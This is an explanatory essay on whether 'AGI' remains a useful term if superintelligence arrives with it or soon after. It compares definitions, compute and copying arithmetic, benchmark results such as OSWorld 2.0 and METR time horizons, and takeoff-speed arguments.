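# Is "AGI" still a useful term if superintelligence follows soon or arrives with it?

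## What the two words mean, and two ways the things could arrive together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most human mental work about as well as people can. Superintelligence, or ASI, means a machine far better than people at nearly everything. People usually expect AGI to come first, with companies, governments and workers seeing it arrive and having some time to respond before anything stronger exists. But superintelligence might follow within months, or the first machine good enough to count as AGI might already be superintelligent. Either case raises the question of whether "AGI" is still a useful term.

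In the autumn of 2026, people with a stake in the answer began to claim that AGI or superintelligence had arrived. On 3 September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays an account of the briefing in which Brockman granted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the launch materials contain no formal claim. Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared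 within the week that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts AGI two to three years away, down from the five to ten years he gave in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he thinks AI still lacks lasting learning from new experience, memory that holds up over long tasks, and reasoning without basic mistakes.

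By November the argument had moved from "AGI" to "superintelligence". Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed) that he had worked out with the company's model, Claude. Nobody had checked the proof when Giella (2026) wrote about it in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Elon Musk took the proof to show that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that this would be "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", given that no machine can yet drive a car entirely unaided, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange. That same weekend Alexandr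 Wang, who runs Meta's AI effort, Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" (Anews, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026).

In under twelve weeks, the public debate moved from whether AGI had arrived to whether superintelligence had, though nobody had settled the first question. According to NDTV, Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. That is sooner than Hassabis expects AGI. The two may disagree about how fast the technology is moving, but they probably also mean different things by the words.

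### Where the words came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term "AGI". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, but it caught on only after about 2002, when the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg took it up.

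According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a name for a small community. He wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, programs that do only the task they were built for. Most of the field had retreated to such programs after earlier promises failed, and Goertzel tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who still talked of thinking machines looked like "a nutcase". His early definition, which made no reference to human-level ability, called for a system that could solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones, with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control.

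In this original sense, how general a machine is doesn't depend on how good it is. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here.

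Most people did not follow them, because by then the word had come to imply a comparison with humans. Legg and the theorist Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence by what an agent achieves and left out self-understanding. Others preferred the term "human-level" AI, and Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. People can check whether a machine does a job well enough, and jasmi.news interprets the whole history as a slide towards whatever is measurable and within reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then established the modern meaning of "superintelligence" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using it for machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He saw human-level machines as a milestone on the way there.

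"AGI" first referred to breadth of ability and later came to mean a level of ability. More recently, some people have begun using it for a level above the human one. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean ASI.

### The definitions side by side

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls AGI "a family of related concepts" and lists eight of them. They are easier to compare if we ask who each one measures the machine against, which tasks it covers, and how many of those tasks the machine must succeed at.

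OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Surveys of AI researchers have tended to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Vincent Müller and Bostrom defined by the typical human's performance in most professions. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt's "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) has to match the best professionals. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a psychological theory of human cognition to split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and scored models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Holden Karnofsky defines "transformative AI" only by the size of its effect on society, without comparing it to humans.

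*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines five levels from AGI to superintelligence, based on performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one outperforms half of skilled adults, an "expert" one 90 percent, a "virtuoso" 99 percent, and a "superhuman" one everyone. The paper rates narrow systems separately, so a program that is superhuman at one game gets no credit for generality, and it uses another scale for autonomy. It places the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest general level.

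*From AGI to ASI*, by another Google DeepMind group (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the widest gap between the two words. It places AGI at the level of the median human and ASI above that of entire research fields. The paper, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, first appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised.

| Definition | Compared with whom | On which tasks | On how many |
|---|---|---|---|
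| AGI, OpenAI's charter | "Humans", with no further detail | Economically valuable work | Most |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Human professions | Most |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | The median skilled adult | Non-physical | A wide range |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Cognitive | Most |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | All ten, for a full score |
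| TED-AI, Greenblatt | The best human professionals | Cognitive | Virtually all |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky | Nobody; the test is an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution | Any | No set number |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Humans, exceeded greatly | Cognitive, in all domains of interest | Virtually all |
| Superhuman AGI, Morris and colleagues | Every individual human | Non-physical | A wide range |
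| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years | All domains of human activity | Virtually all |

Some differences that look like hair-splitting are large. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the "competent" rung of Morris and colleagues, yet the median person and the median skilled adult are different people. The median person cannot read a chest X-ray at all; the median radiologist does it for a living. "HLMI" is slippery too. Sarma and colleagues use it in one place for machines as good as a typical human in most professions and in another for machines that outperform humans at every task. (Language models drafted most of their text, and the human authors checked it.)

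Most of the definitions of AGI in the table leave out physical work. HLMI would include some, since many professions require it, and OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether AGI includes it.

The last row has odd details because people get more capable as their tools improve, so a bar set at "better than humans" keeps moving. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues therefore have the experts work on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and require the machine to beat them in a tenth of the time or less. They considered but did not adopt a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference. They also concede that a machine that only matched experts in every area would "arguably" already be a form of superintelligence. They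 have no name for such a machine, which falls between their two definitions.

Below, "AGI" means a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" means a system far beyond humans in virtually all domains, except in discussions of other people's definitions.

### Two marks on one line

Genewein and colleagues can afford loose definitions because they have a measure of intelligence in the background that makes no mention of people. Legg and Hutter proposed it in 2007. Informally, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn that into a number, take every task that a computer could in principle simulate, together with every rule for rewarding success that a computer could apply. Let the agent try each one, note the reward it can expect to collect, and add the results up, with simple tasks counting for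 more:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all tasks μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected reward on the task μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each additional bit halves a task's weight, so a task that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

A theoretical agent called AIXI, which Hutter defined, has the highest possible score by construction. Other agents can beat it at some tasks, but none has a higher weighted average. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, but programs can approximate AIXI from below and get closer with more computing power. Agents therefore fall on a continuum from useless to AIXI, and both the median human and a research field of tens of thousands of people are somewhere on it. "AGI" and "superintelligence" are marks that people have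 put on this continuum at places that interest them. Nothing in the mathematics changes at either mark, and Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

Less follows from this than one might think. Nobody has a Legg-Hutter score for a person or for Claude, and Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the measure literally. It also averages over a vast number of tasks that no human will ever care about, so they allow that one might restrict it to tasks of human interest, though it would then lose many of its mathematical guarantees. An arbitrary point can also still be useful. Sixty-five is an arbitrary age, but whole pension systems have been built around it. A threshold is useful if people act when a system reaches it, which requires that they notice and have time to act.

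Even if capability rises along a continuous scale, there may be no time between AGI and superintelligence. AI companies release models one at a time, each some distance above the last. If that distance is large enough, or the two thresholds are close enough together, a single release can cross both.

### Two senses of "together"

People who say that AGI and superintelligence will arrive together might mean that a single system will meet both definitions on the day it first exists. Under most pairs of definitions, every superintelligence is also an AGI, since a machine far better than people at virtually everything is at least as good as the median person at most things. The first superintelligence therefore cannot arrive before the first AGI. It can itself be the first AGI, in which case no machine that was merely AGI came before it.

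In the other, weaker sense of "arrive together", the first system is AGI but not superintelligent, and a second, superintelligent system follows too soon for anyone to use the time in between.

These claims need different evidence. A single system would meet both definitions at once only if the last improvement that made it an AGI also left it superintelligent. That depends on how unevenly its skills have developed and how far apart the two thresholds are. Whether superintelligence follows soon after AGI in a separate system depends on how fast progress is after AGI. Someone could reject the first claim and still expect a superintelligent system within weeks of the first AGI.

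Definitions alone can largely determine whether AGI and superintelligence arrive together. Suppose AGI means TED-AI, a machine that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means what Anews says Wang uses it to mean, systems that "could outperform the best humans in virtually every field". These definitions describe nearly the same machine, so for anybody who holds both, AGI and superintelligence arrive together however the technology develops. Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, thinks AGI arrived with language models. If superintelligence has to beat tens of thousands of experts, then on his reading the interval between the two had already lasted about three years by late 2026. As Genewein and colleagues define the two words, the gap in capability is wide enough that how fast a system might cross it depends only on facts about the technology.

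Under some definitions, superintelligence could come before AGI. Suppose AGI has to do most human jobs, including physical ones, as on Nilsson's test, while superintelligence has to excel only at thinking. A machine might then outclass every living scientist before any machine could do a plumber's work. LeCun's complaint about driving concerns a similar gap. He rejects the word "superintelligence" because this skill is missing, but someone with a purely cognitive definition could accept his facts and still use the word.

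Whether the interval between AGI and superintelligence is long enough to be useful depends on who has to act in it. A company can halt a training run in a day, but a legislature may need a year or more to pass a law, and a worker who has to retrain may need several. Six months would give the company ample time and the other two very little. Outsiders would also start late. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it visibly affects society. They also doubt that controlled tests could establish the broad capabilities that matter most. If a government learned of AGI four months late, it would have only two of the six months left to act.

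The definition of AGI also affects how long the gap is, since a lower bar would be met earlier, leaving more time before superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

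## Why the first human-level machine would already exceed people at many tasks

The first machine to count as AGI will probably have passed the human level on some tasks years before reaching it on others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because existing models already are and lack only the breadth to count as AGI. The machine will also be a computer program, so its owner can speed it up, copy it and combine what the copies learn. If these advantages are large enough, the first AGI might also be a superintelligence.

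### What a mind gains by being software

Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that software has over brains, all of which grow with computing power. A language model can read several books in seconds. More hardware lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. It can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and current models have memorised large parts of the internet. It can move to a new computer when the old one wears out, and its owner can pause it for a year and restart it.

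Bostrom drew up a similar list in 2014. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to his book, computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. The systems built from these components have so far gained much less speed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, introduces a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) of 108 long computer tasks, the median of which takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Steel.dev, a software company that keeps a leaderboard for the test, lists GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task on a subset of them. Astra was therefore a little over twice as fast as a person, but it earned only about 73 percent of the available credit.

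Unlike people, AI systems can be copied exactly. Each new radiologist spends more than ten years in training, however many radiologists there already are. But once one AI system can read a chest X-ray, its owner can have a thousand equally good copies the same afternoon. Each copy includes the system's memory as well as its code, so it keeps the experience the original gained on the job.

Copies can also share what they learn afterwards. A company can record what one copy saw and did, and train the others on the recording. Copies with identical internals can share more directly. When a model learns, the training program calculates small changes to the numbers inside it. The program can average these changes across thousands of copies and apply the result to all of them. Genewein and colleagues warn that recordings of someone else's decisions are sometimes not enough to learn from. For example,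 if doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, a system that only reads the records may conclude that the drug kills people.

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this kind of pooling could turn the first AGI into a superintelligence. He was interviewing Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. Patel imagined a model that can learn on the job as well as a person does, and whose maker puts an instance into every occupation and merges what the instances learn. The resulting model could do every job in the economy, which no human can, and Patel would call it functionally superintelligent even if nobody had improved the learning method.

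Patel guesses that new staff at Sutskever's company need about six months to become productive, and a machine that learned at a human pace would need about as long. Sutskever doubted that a single company would end up with an all-purpose worker. He called the argument for it valid, but had a strong intuition that firms would specialise, each devoting so much computing power and experience to its own niche that rivals wouldn't bother to follow. Pooling what is learned in different jobs also depends on continual learning (learning lastingly from experience after training), which Hassabis says AI still lacks. A model that did every job only as well as the people now doing it would fall between AGI and ASI as Genewein and colleagues define them, in a range that has no name.

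Software also has drawbacks compared with brains, which may be able to compute with less energy. Genewein and colleagues relay an argument from N. Lawrence that the slowness of human communication is partly an advantage. People can take in and give out very little information compared with what their brains process, so they have to compress the world into deep models and abstractions. A machine without this limit might never need to form such abstractions, or might form different ones. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some human abstractions, but nobody knows whether it gives them enough.

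### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5* compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

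Copying an AGI creates more minds, and faster chips make each one think faster, but neither improves the quality of its thinking. The first AGI would therefore arguably be a collective superintelligence from the start, perhaps with some of the speed advantage as well.

The size of that collective depends on how many copies its owner can afford to run, and a rough calculation gives an idea. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Producing one token afterwards takes about 2N operations. The hardware that trained the model could therefore produce, in the time that training took,

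6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The number of tokens the training machines could later generate doesn't depend on the model's size. Suppose that training used 15 trillion tokens and took 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same machines could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.8 million a second. If one AI worker needs 10 tokens a second, roughly three times the speed of ordinary speech, that is enough for 580,000 workers. Running 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would work as many hours as about 2.4 million full-time employees.

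Most of what the calculation leaves out would lower the number. Chips run less efficiently when generating tokens one at a time than when training on whole texts at once. Each new token takes more computation when the preceding text is long. Workers have to read as well as write, and many current models produce pages of private reasoning for every line of useful output. The company will also want some of its hardware for customers and experiments. However, companies now follow the initial training with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success, so they own more hardware than the 6ND estimate implies. A tenfold cut would still leave 58,000 workers, as many as a very large company employs.

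Current prices suggest that the discount should be steep. Snorkel AI, a research partner on the *OSWorld 2.0* benchmark, estimates on its leaderboard that Claude Opus 4.7 cost $35.80 per attempted task and completed 13.9 percent of them in one configuration. That is about $258 per completed task, more than most office workers would cost for the hour and a half or so that each would take a person. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of about 1.5 and more efficient methods about 3. At that rate, the budget that ran 58,000 workers would run 3.7 million three years later.

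These numbers come surprisingly close to Genewein and colleagues' bar for ASI. Thirty thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year would put in 600 million hours over the ten years they are allowed. The machine is allowed one year, in which 580,000 copies running nonstop would put in five billion hours. Measured in hours, the first AGI clears the bar eight times over. But nobody would expect half a million people of median ability to solve a problem that had defeated an entire research field, however long they worked.

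### Where extra copies stop helping

Some work can't be split among several people. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who thinks and reads ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at the same time find it only a little sooner than one person would.

Even a small part of a project that can't be divided among workers limits how much a huge workforce can speed it up. Suppose 5 percent of a project has to happen in sequence and workers can split up the rest perfectly. With n workers, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/n). Twenty workers finish it about ten times as fast as one. Half a million finish it just under twenty times as fast, and adding more workers can't raise the speedup above twenty. If each worker also thinks ten times as fast, the limit rises to 200, provided the sequential steps consist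 of thinking rather than waiting for experiments to finish.

Human science may already have run into limits of this kind. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter says he counted the significant advances on four published lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, which would mean total output stayed flat. He thinks the cause is limited attention, since no scientist can read more than a small fraction of what the others write. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, an ultra-thin material, thinks the problems themselves got harder. The first graphene experiments needed a flake and a few wires, but within years a publishable result required stacking several flawless layers in exact alignment.

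The count is weak evidence, because the comment doesn't include the data and people who compile lists of great discoveries may give each century a similar number of places. But the two explanations have very different consequences for machines. If attention is the bottleneck, copies that can absorb one another's findings directly would largely escape it, whereas if the easy discoveries have gone, copies will find the remaining ones as hard as people do.

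Copies are also alike. When Patel asked what a million Sutskevers on a server would achieve, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research needs "people who think differently rather than the same". A simple calculation supports him. If 101 judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 60 percent of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Copies of one model fall somewhere in between, because chance affects what each one writes. Sutskever thinks that models from different companies resemble one another because they have learned from the same data, and that competition between agents might push them towards different approaches.

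The copies' sameness matters less when good answers are easy to tell from bad ones. If half a million copies each attempt a proof and a computer can check the proofs, only one needs to succeed. For a question such as which research project to start, somebody still has to pick the best of half a million proposals, so copying helps most with work that machines can check.

### The profile of late 2026

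AI is also already strongest at work that can be checked. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI, many of which include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. They also cite an OpenAI proof about a version of the equations for fluid flow, a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, and two candidate refutations of a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. AI has also translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It found nearly a thousand security holes in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and drafted patches for them.

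Some of these mathematical results may turn out to be wrong, especially those without a Lean proof, and even a Lean proof does not show that a theorem was worth proving. Many of the runs were also very expensive. Still, the median person could not have produced any of this, and most professionals could not have done it as quickly.

AI agents, models that operate a computer by themselves, still often fail at long pieces of ordinary office work. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank, and get an employee's details from an old report. It must also notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A careful junior employee could do this in a morning. In June 2026 the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed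 20.6 percent of the tasks. The same model had scored 83.5 percent on an earlier version of the test, whose tasks take a person about two minutes.

According to the paper's analysis, the agents handled individual clicks and commands well but had trouble keeping track of a long task. They forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. Some tasks that people find easy remained hard for them.

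Scores have risen quickly since June. Snorkel AI now lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3 percent, but another entry for the same model at the same setting shows 31.4 percent, without explanation. Steel.dev identifies the lower figure as Snorkel's independent run and cautions that the tasks and grading changed between releases of the benchmark. Depending on which score is used, the best result has risen by about half or somewhat more than doubled in a few months.

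To complete a task fully, an agent must pass every checkpoint, and tasks have about 27 on average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Claude Opus 5's partial score is roughly 78 percent. If it had that chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would finish only about one task in a thousand. It finishes several hundred in a thousand, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. It does some tasks perfectly and others badly, and Snorkel AI finds that even leading agents complete almost none of the longest ones. AI performance is uneven within office work, as well as between office work and mathematics.

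Results on other leaderboards on the same site look similarly uneven. GPT-6 Astra leads one for scientific workflows drawn from researchers' own work, with 68.1 percent, and one for building financial models in spreadsheets, with 15.8 percent. The two tests differ in difficulty and the site gives no human scores for either, so the gap doesn't prove that Astra is better at scientific work than at financial modeling. It does show that a high score on one test is a poor predictor of the score on another.

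METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to put many tasks on one scale by timing how long people take to do them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is an update that covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

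Whether a horizon of a week is enough for an office job depends largely on how often the model has to succeed. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Its 80 percent horizon is then about 13 hours, and an employer who wanted it to succeed 99 times in 100 could leave it alone for only about 35 minutes. Real models may not fail at a constant rate, but any model that does worse on longer tasks will have a shorter horizon when it has to succeed more often. The same is true of people, though most of them notice and fix more of their own mistakes.

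The METR update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article attributes this to reinforcement learning's need for a clear signal of success. Code can be checked by running it, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was good. If that is right, judgment will keep lagging until someone finds a way to train it.

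The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even METR's horizons overstate what AI models can do, because tests that a computer can grade tend to leave out the messiness of real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is an important check, but staff probably give better models harder tasks, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved.

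### Why the last skill sets the interval

AI could fix its weaknesses without immediately becoming superintelligent, and a toy model shows why. In the model, a machine has three skills with invented scores, where 0 is the human level and 2 is the bar for superintelligence.

| Skill | Level now | Gain per year | Reaches the human level | Reaches the superintelligence bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3 | Not needed | Already has | Already has |
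| Long projects | −1 | 1 | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Dexterity | −2 | 0.5 | Year 4 | Year 8 |

If both AGI and superintelligence require all three skills, AGI arrives in year 4, when the machine's hands become as skilled as a person's. By then the machine is at +3 in both mathematics and long projects, well above the superintelligence bar of +2. Superintelligence arrives only in year 8, because the machine's hands need four more years to improve from 0 to +2.

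Other definitions give other dates for exactly the same machine.

| What the definitions require | AGI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three skills for both | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Only the two mental skills for both | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| Any two skills for AGI, all three for superintelligence | Year 1 | Year 8 | 7 years |
| All three skills for AGI, any two for superintelligence | Year 4 | Year 3 | Superintelligence comes a year earlier |

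Genewein and colleagues' definitions most resemble the third row, since their ASI has to cover a wider range of tasks than their AGI. Musk is willing to call a machine superintelligent for its mathematics alone, which is closer to the fourth row.

When both definitions require the same skills, the general result is simple. Call the skill that reaches the human level latest the last skill. On the day AGI arrives, the last skill has only just reached the human level, so it still has to cover the whole distance to the superintelligence bar. Hence

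interval ≥ (distance between the bars) / (speed of the last skill)

where the speed is the average over that stretch. The interval can be longer, because some other skill may have reached the human level earlier and be climbing more slowly. Add a fourth skill to the first case, starting at −0.5 and gaining 0.25 a year. It reaches the human level in year 2, so AGI still arrives in year 4, but it doesn't reach the superintelligence bar until year 10, and the interval grows from four years to six.

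The formula doesn't include the machine's best skills, so raising its mathematics from +3 to +30 changes none of the dates in the first row. Uneven abilities explain why the first AGI will be superhuman at many things, but they cannot by themselves make AGI and superintelligence arrive together. For that to happen, either the last skill to reach human level must improve in a sudden jump, or the thresholds in the two definitions must overlap.

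AGI and superintelligence can overlap without any new technology. If someone pairs Greenblatt's TED-AI with Wang's definition of superintelligence, the distance in the formula is already close to zero. In the fourth row, the definition of superintelligence leaves out the skill that delays AGI.

If ability on long projects rises 1 point a year and a company releases a model every four months, each release gains a third of a point. A single release would need about six releases' worth of progress to jump from just below the human level to the superintelligence bar. METR's steady doubling doesn't suggest a jump that large, although a trend measured on past models can't rule it out.

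Performance can jump on tasks with many steps, where a small gain in reliability has a large effect. An agent that passes each of 27 independent checkpoints 90 percent of the time completes about 6 percent of its tasks. At 99 percent per checkpoint, it completes 76 percent. If agents fail at long projects mostly because they don't check their own work, one better method of checking could take them from hopeless to dependable within a single release. They would still be far from superhuman, since an agent that files every expense claim correctly has only matched a good clerk. Continual learning might do more, because models that learned on the job could improve at many skills at once.

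Copying could also take a machine from human level to superintelligence at a skill on the same day, if superintelligence is measured by total output, because its owner can run hundreds of thousands of copies. This is probably the best argument that AGI and superintelligence could arrive together, and it works for skills such as programming or searching for security holes. But AI is already further along in those skills than in others. The skills that now seem most likely to reach human level last are judgment, where it is hard to pick out the best of many answers, and dexterity, where each extra copy needs a body. Copying would speed up both much less, except indirectly, by putting more machines to work on AI research.

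## How much the design would have to change between AGI and superintelligence

Machines working on AI research would have less to do if a superintelligence needed nearly the same design as an AGI. "Design" here means a system's structure and the way it learns, not its hardware, training data or what it has learned so far. Several writers think the two designs would hardly differ. They base their arguments on ape brains, the spread of ability among people, the effects of extra computing power on AI, and the idea that today's models lack one crucial thing.

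### A chimpanzee's brain, three times over

Humans have about 86 billion neurons, a figure Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory reached by turning brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cells in it (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*). It improved on the 100 billion that neuroscientists had repeated for years, for which none of the senior researchers she and a colleague surveyed in 2007 could name a source. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimate of 28 billion for chimpanzees. In the cortex, the outer layer responsible for much of thinking, humans have 16 billion neurons and chimpanzees six to seven billion, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*.

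The human brain seems to have much the same plan as the brains of other great apes. Herculano-Houzel found that it contains as many cells as one would expect of any primate brain that size. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has the same layers and mix of cell types as the cortex of other great apes.

Even the human brain's larger size compared with the chimpanzee's may be partly due to slight changes in gene regulation that prolonged growth before birth. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites experiments on lab-grown brain tissue in which one stage of division among the cells that give rise to neurons took 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 in chimpanzee tissue.

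So a threefold enlargement of one brain design seems to separate chimpanzees, which crack nuts with stones, from humans, who have been to the Moon. If an AGI's design can grow in the same way, enlarging it might open a similar gap between the machine and us. Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human brain needed no further changes to invent farming, science and computers, although none of these has much to do with surviving on the African savannah.

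Size may not be the only difference between human and chimpanzee brains. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an older measurement in which the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex but only 17 percent of the chimpanzee's. But Herculano-Houzel's study, reported in Neuroscience News, found the same proportion in humans as in other primates. Extra neurons also have to be in the right place. An elephant has about 251 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion are in its cortex.

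The analogy looks even weaker given how fast AI's computing resources grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient methods, grows roughly tenfold a year: spending on chips rises 2.5-fold, better chips add a factor of 1.5, and better methods add a factor of three. At that rate effective compute triples in under six months. If every tripling did for AI what tripling neurons apparently did for apes, AI would have made about twenty leaps of that size in the past decade, and it plainly hasn't. Perhaps neurons and computing power aren't comparable, but then we can infer little from the ape's extra neurons about what extra chips would do.

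### What natural selection rewarded

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gave the best-known reply to the argument from evolution. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on technology, science or passing on knowledge, so natural selection did little to make chimpanzees good at them. Some simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills may have been available for a long time without spreading. When our ancestors' circumstances changed and these skills became useful, selection could favor those changes one after another, and ability rose quickly.

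Christiano argues that AI companies are in a different position because they try to make each model more useful than the last, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. On this view, the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be fairly good at technology, because people would have developed it for that purpose, and there would be no great leap left at the human level.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo finds this reply plausible but "far from fully convincing". It requires that simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture, which he gives a 50 percent chance. It also requires that humans keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AIs, which he gives a 30 percent chance. He calls both numbers very rough.

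His low figure for the second seems reasonable. Most AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them, and neural networks now underlie every leading model. Researchers also don't design a model's inner workings in detail. They choose a training method, which adjusts billions of numbers in ways nobody fully understands, so they could easily miss something important. Ngo adds that growing hardware may make a late discovery matter more, since an idea that would have given a modest improvement on the computers of 2015 might give an enormous one on those of 2026.

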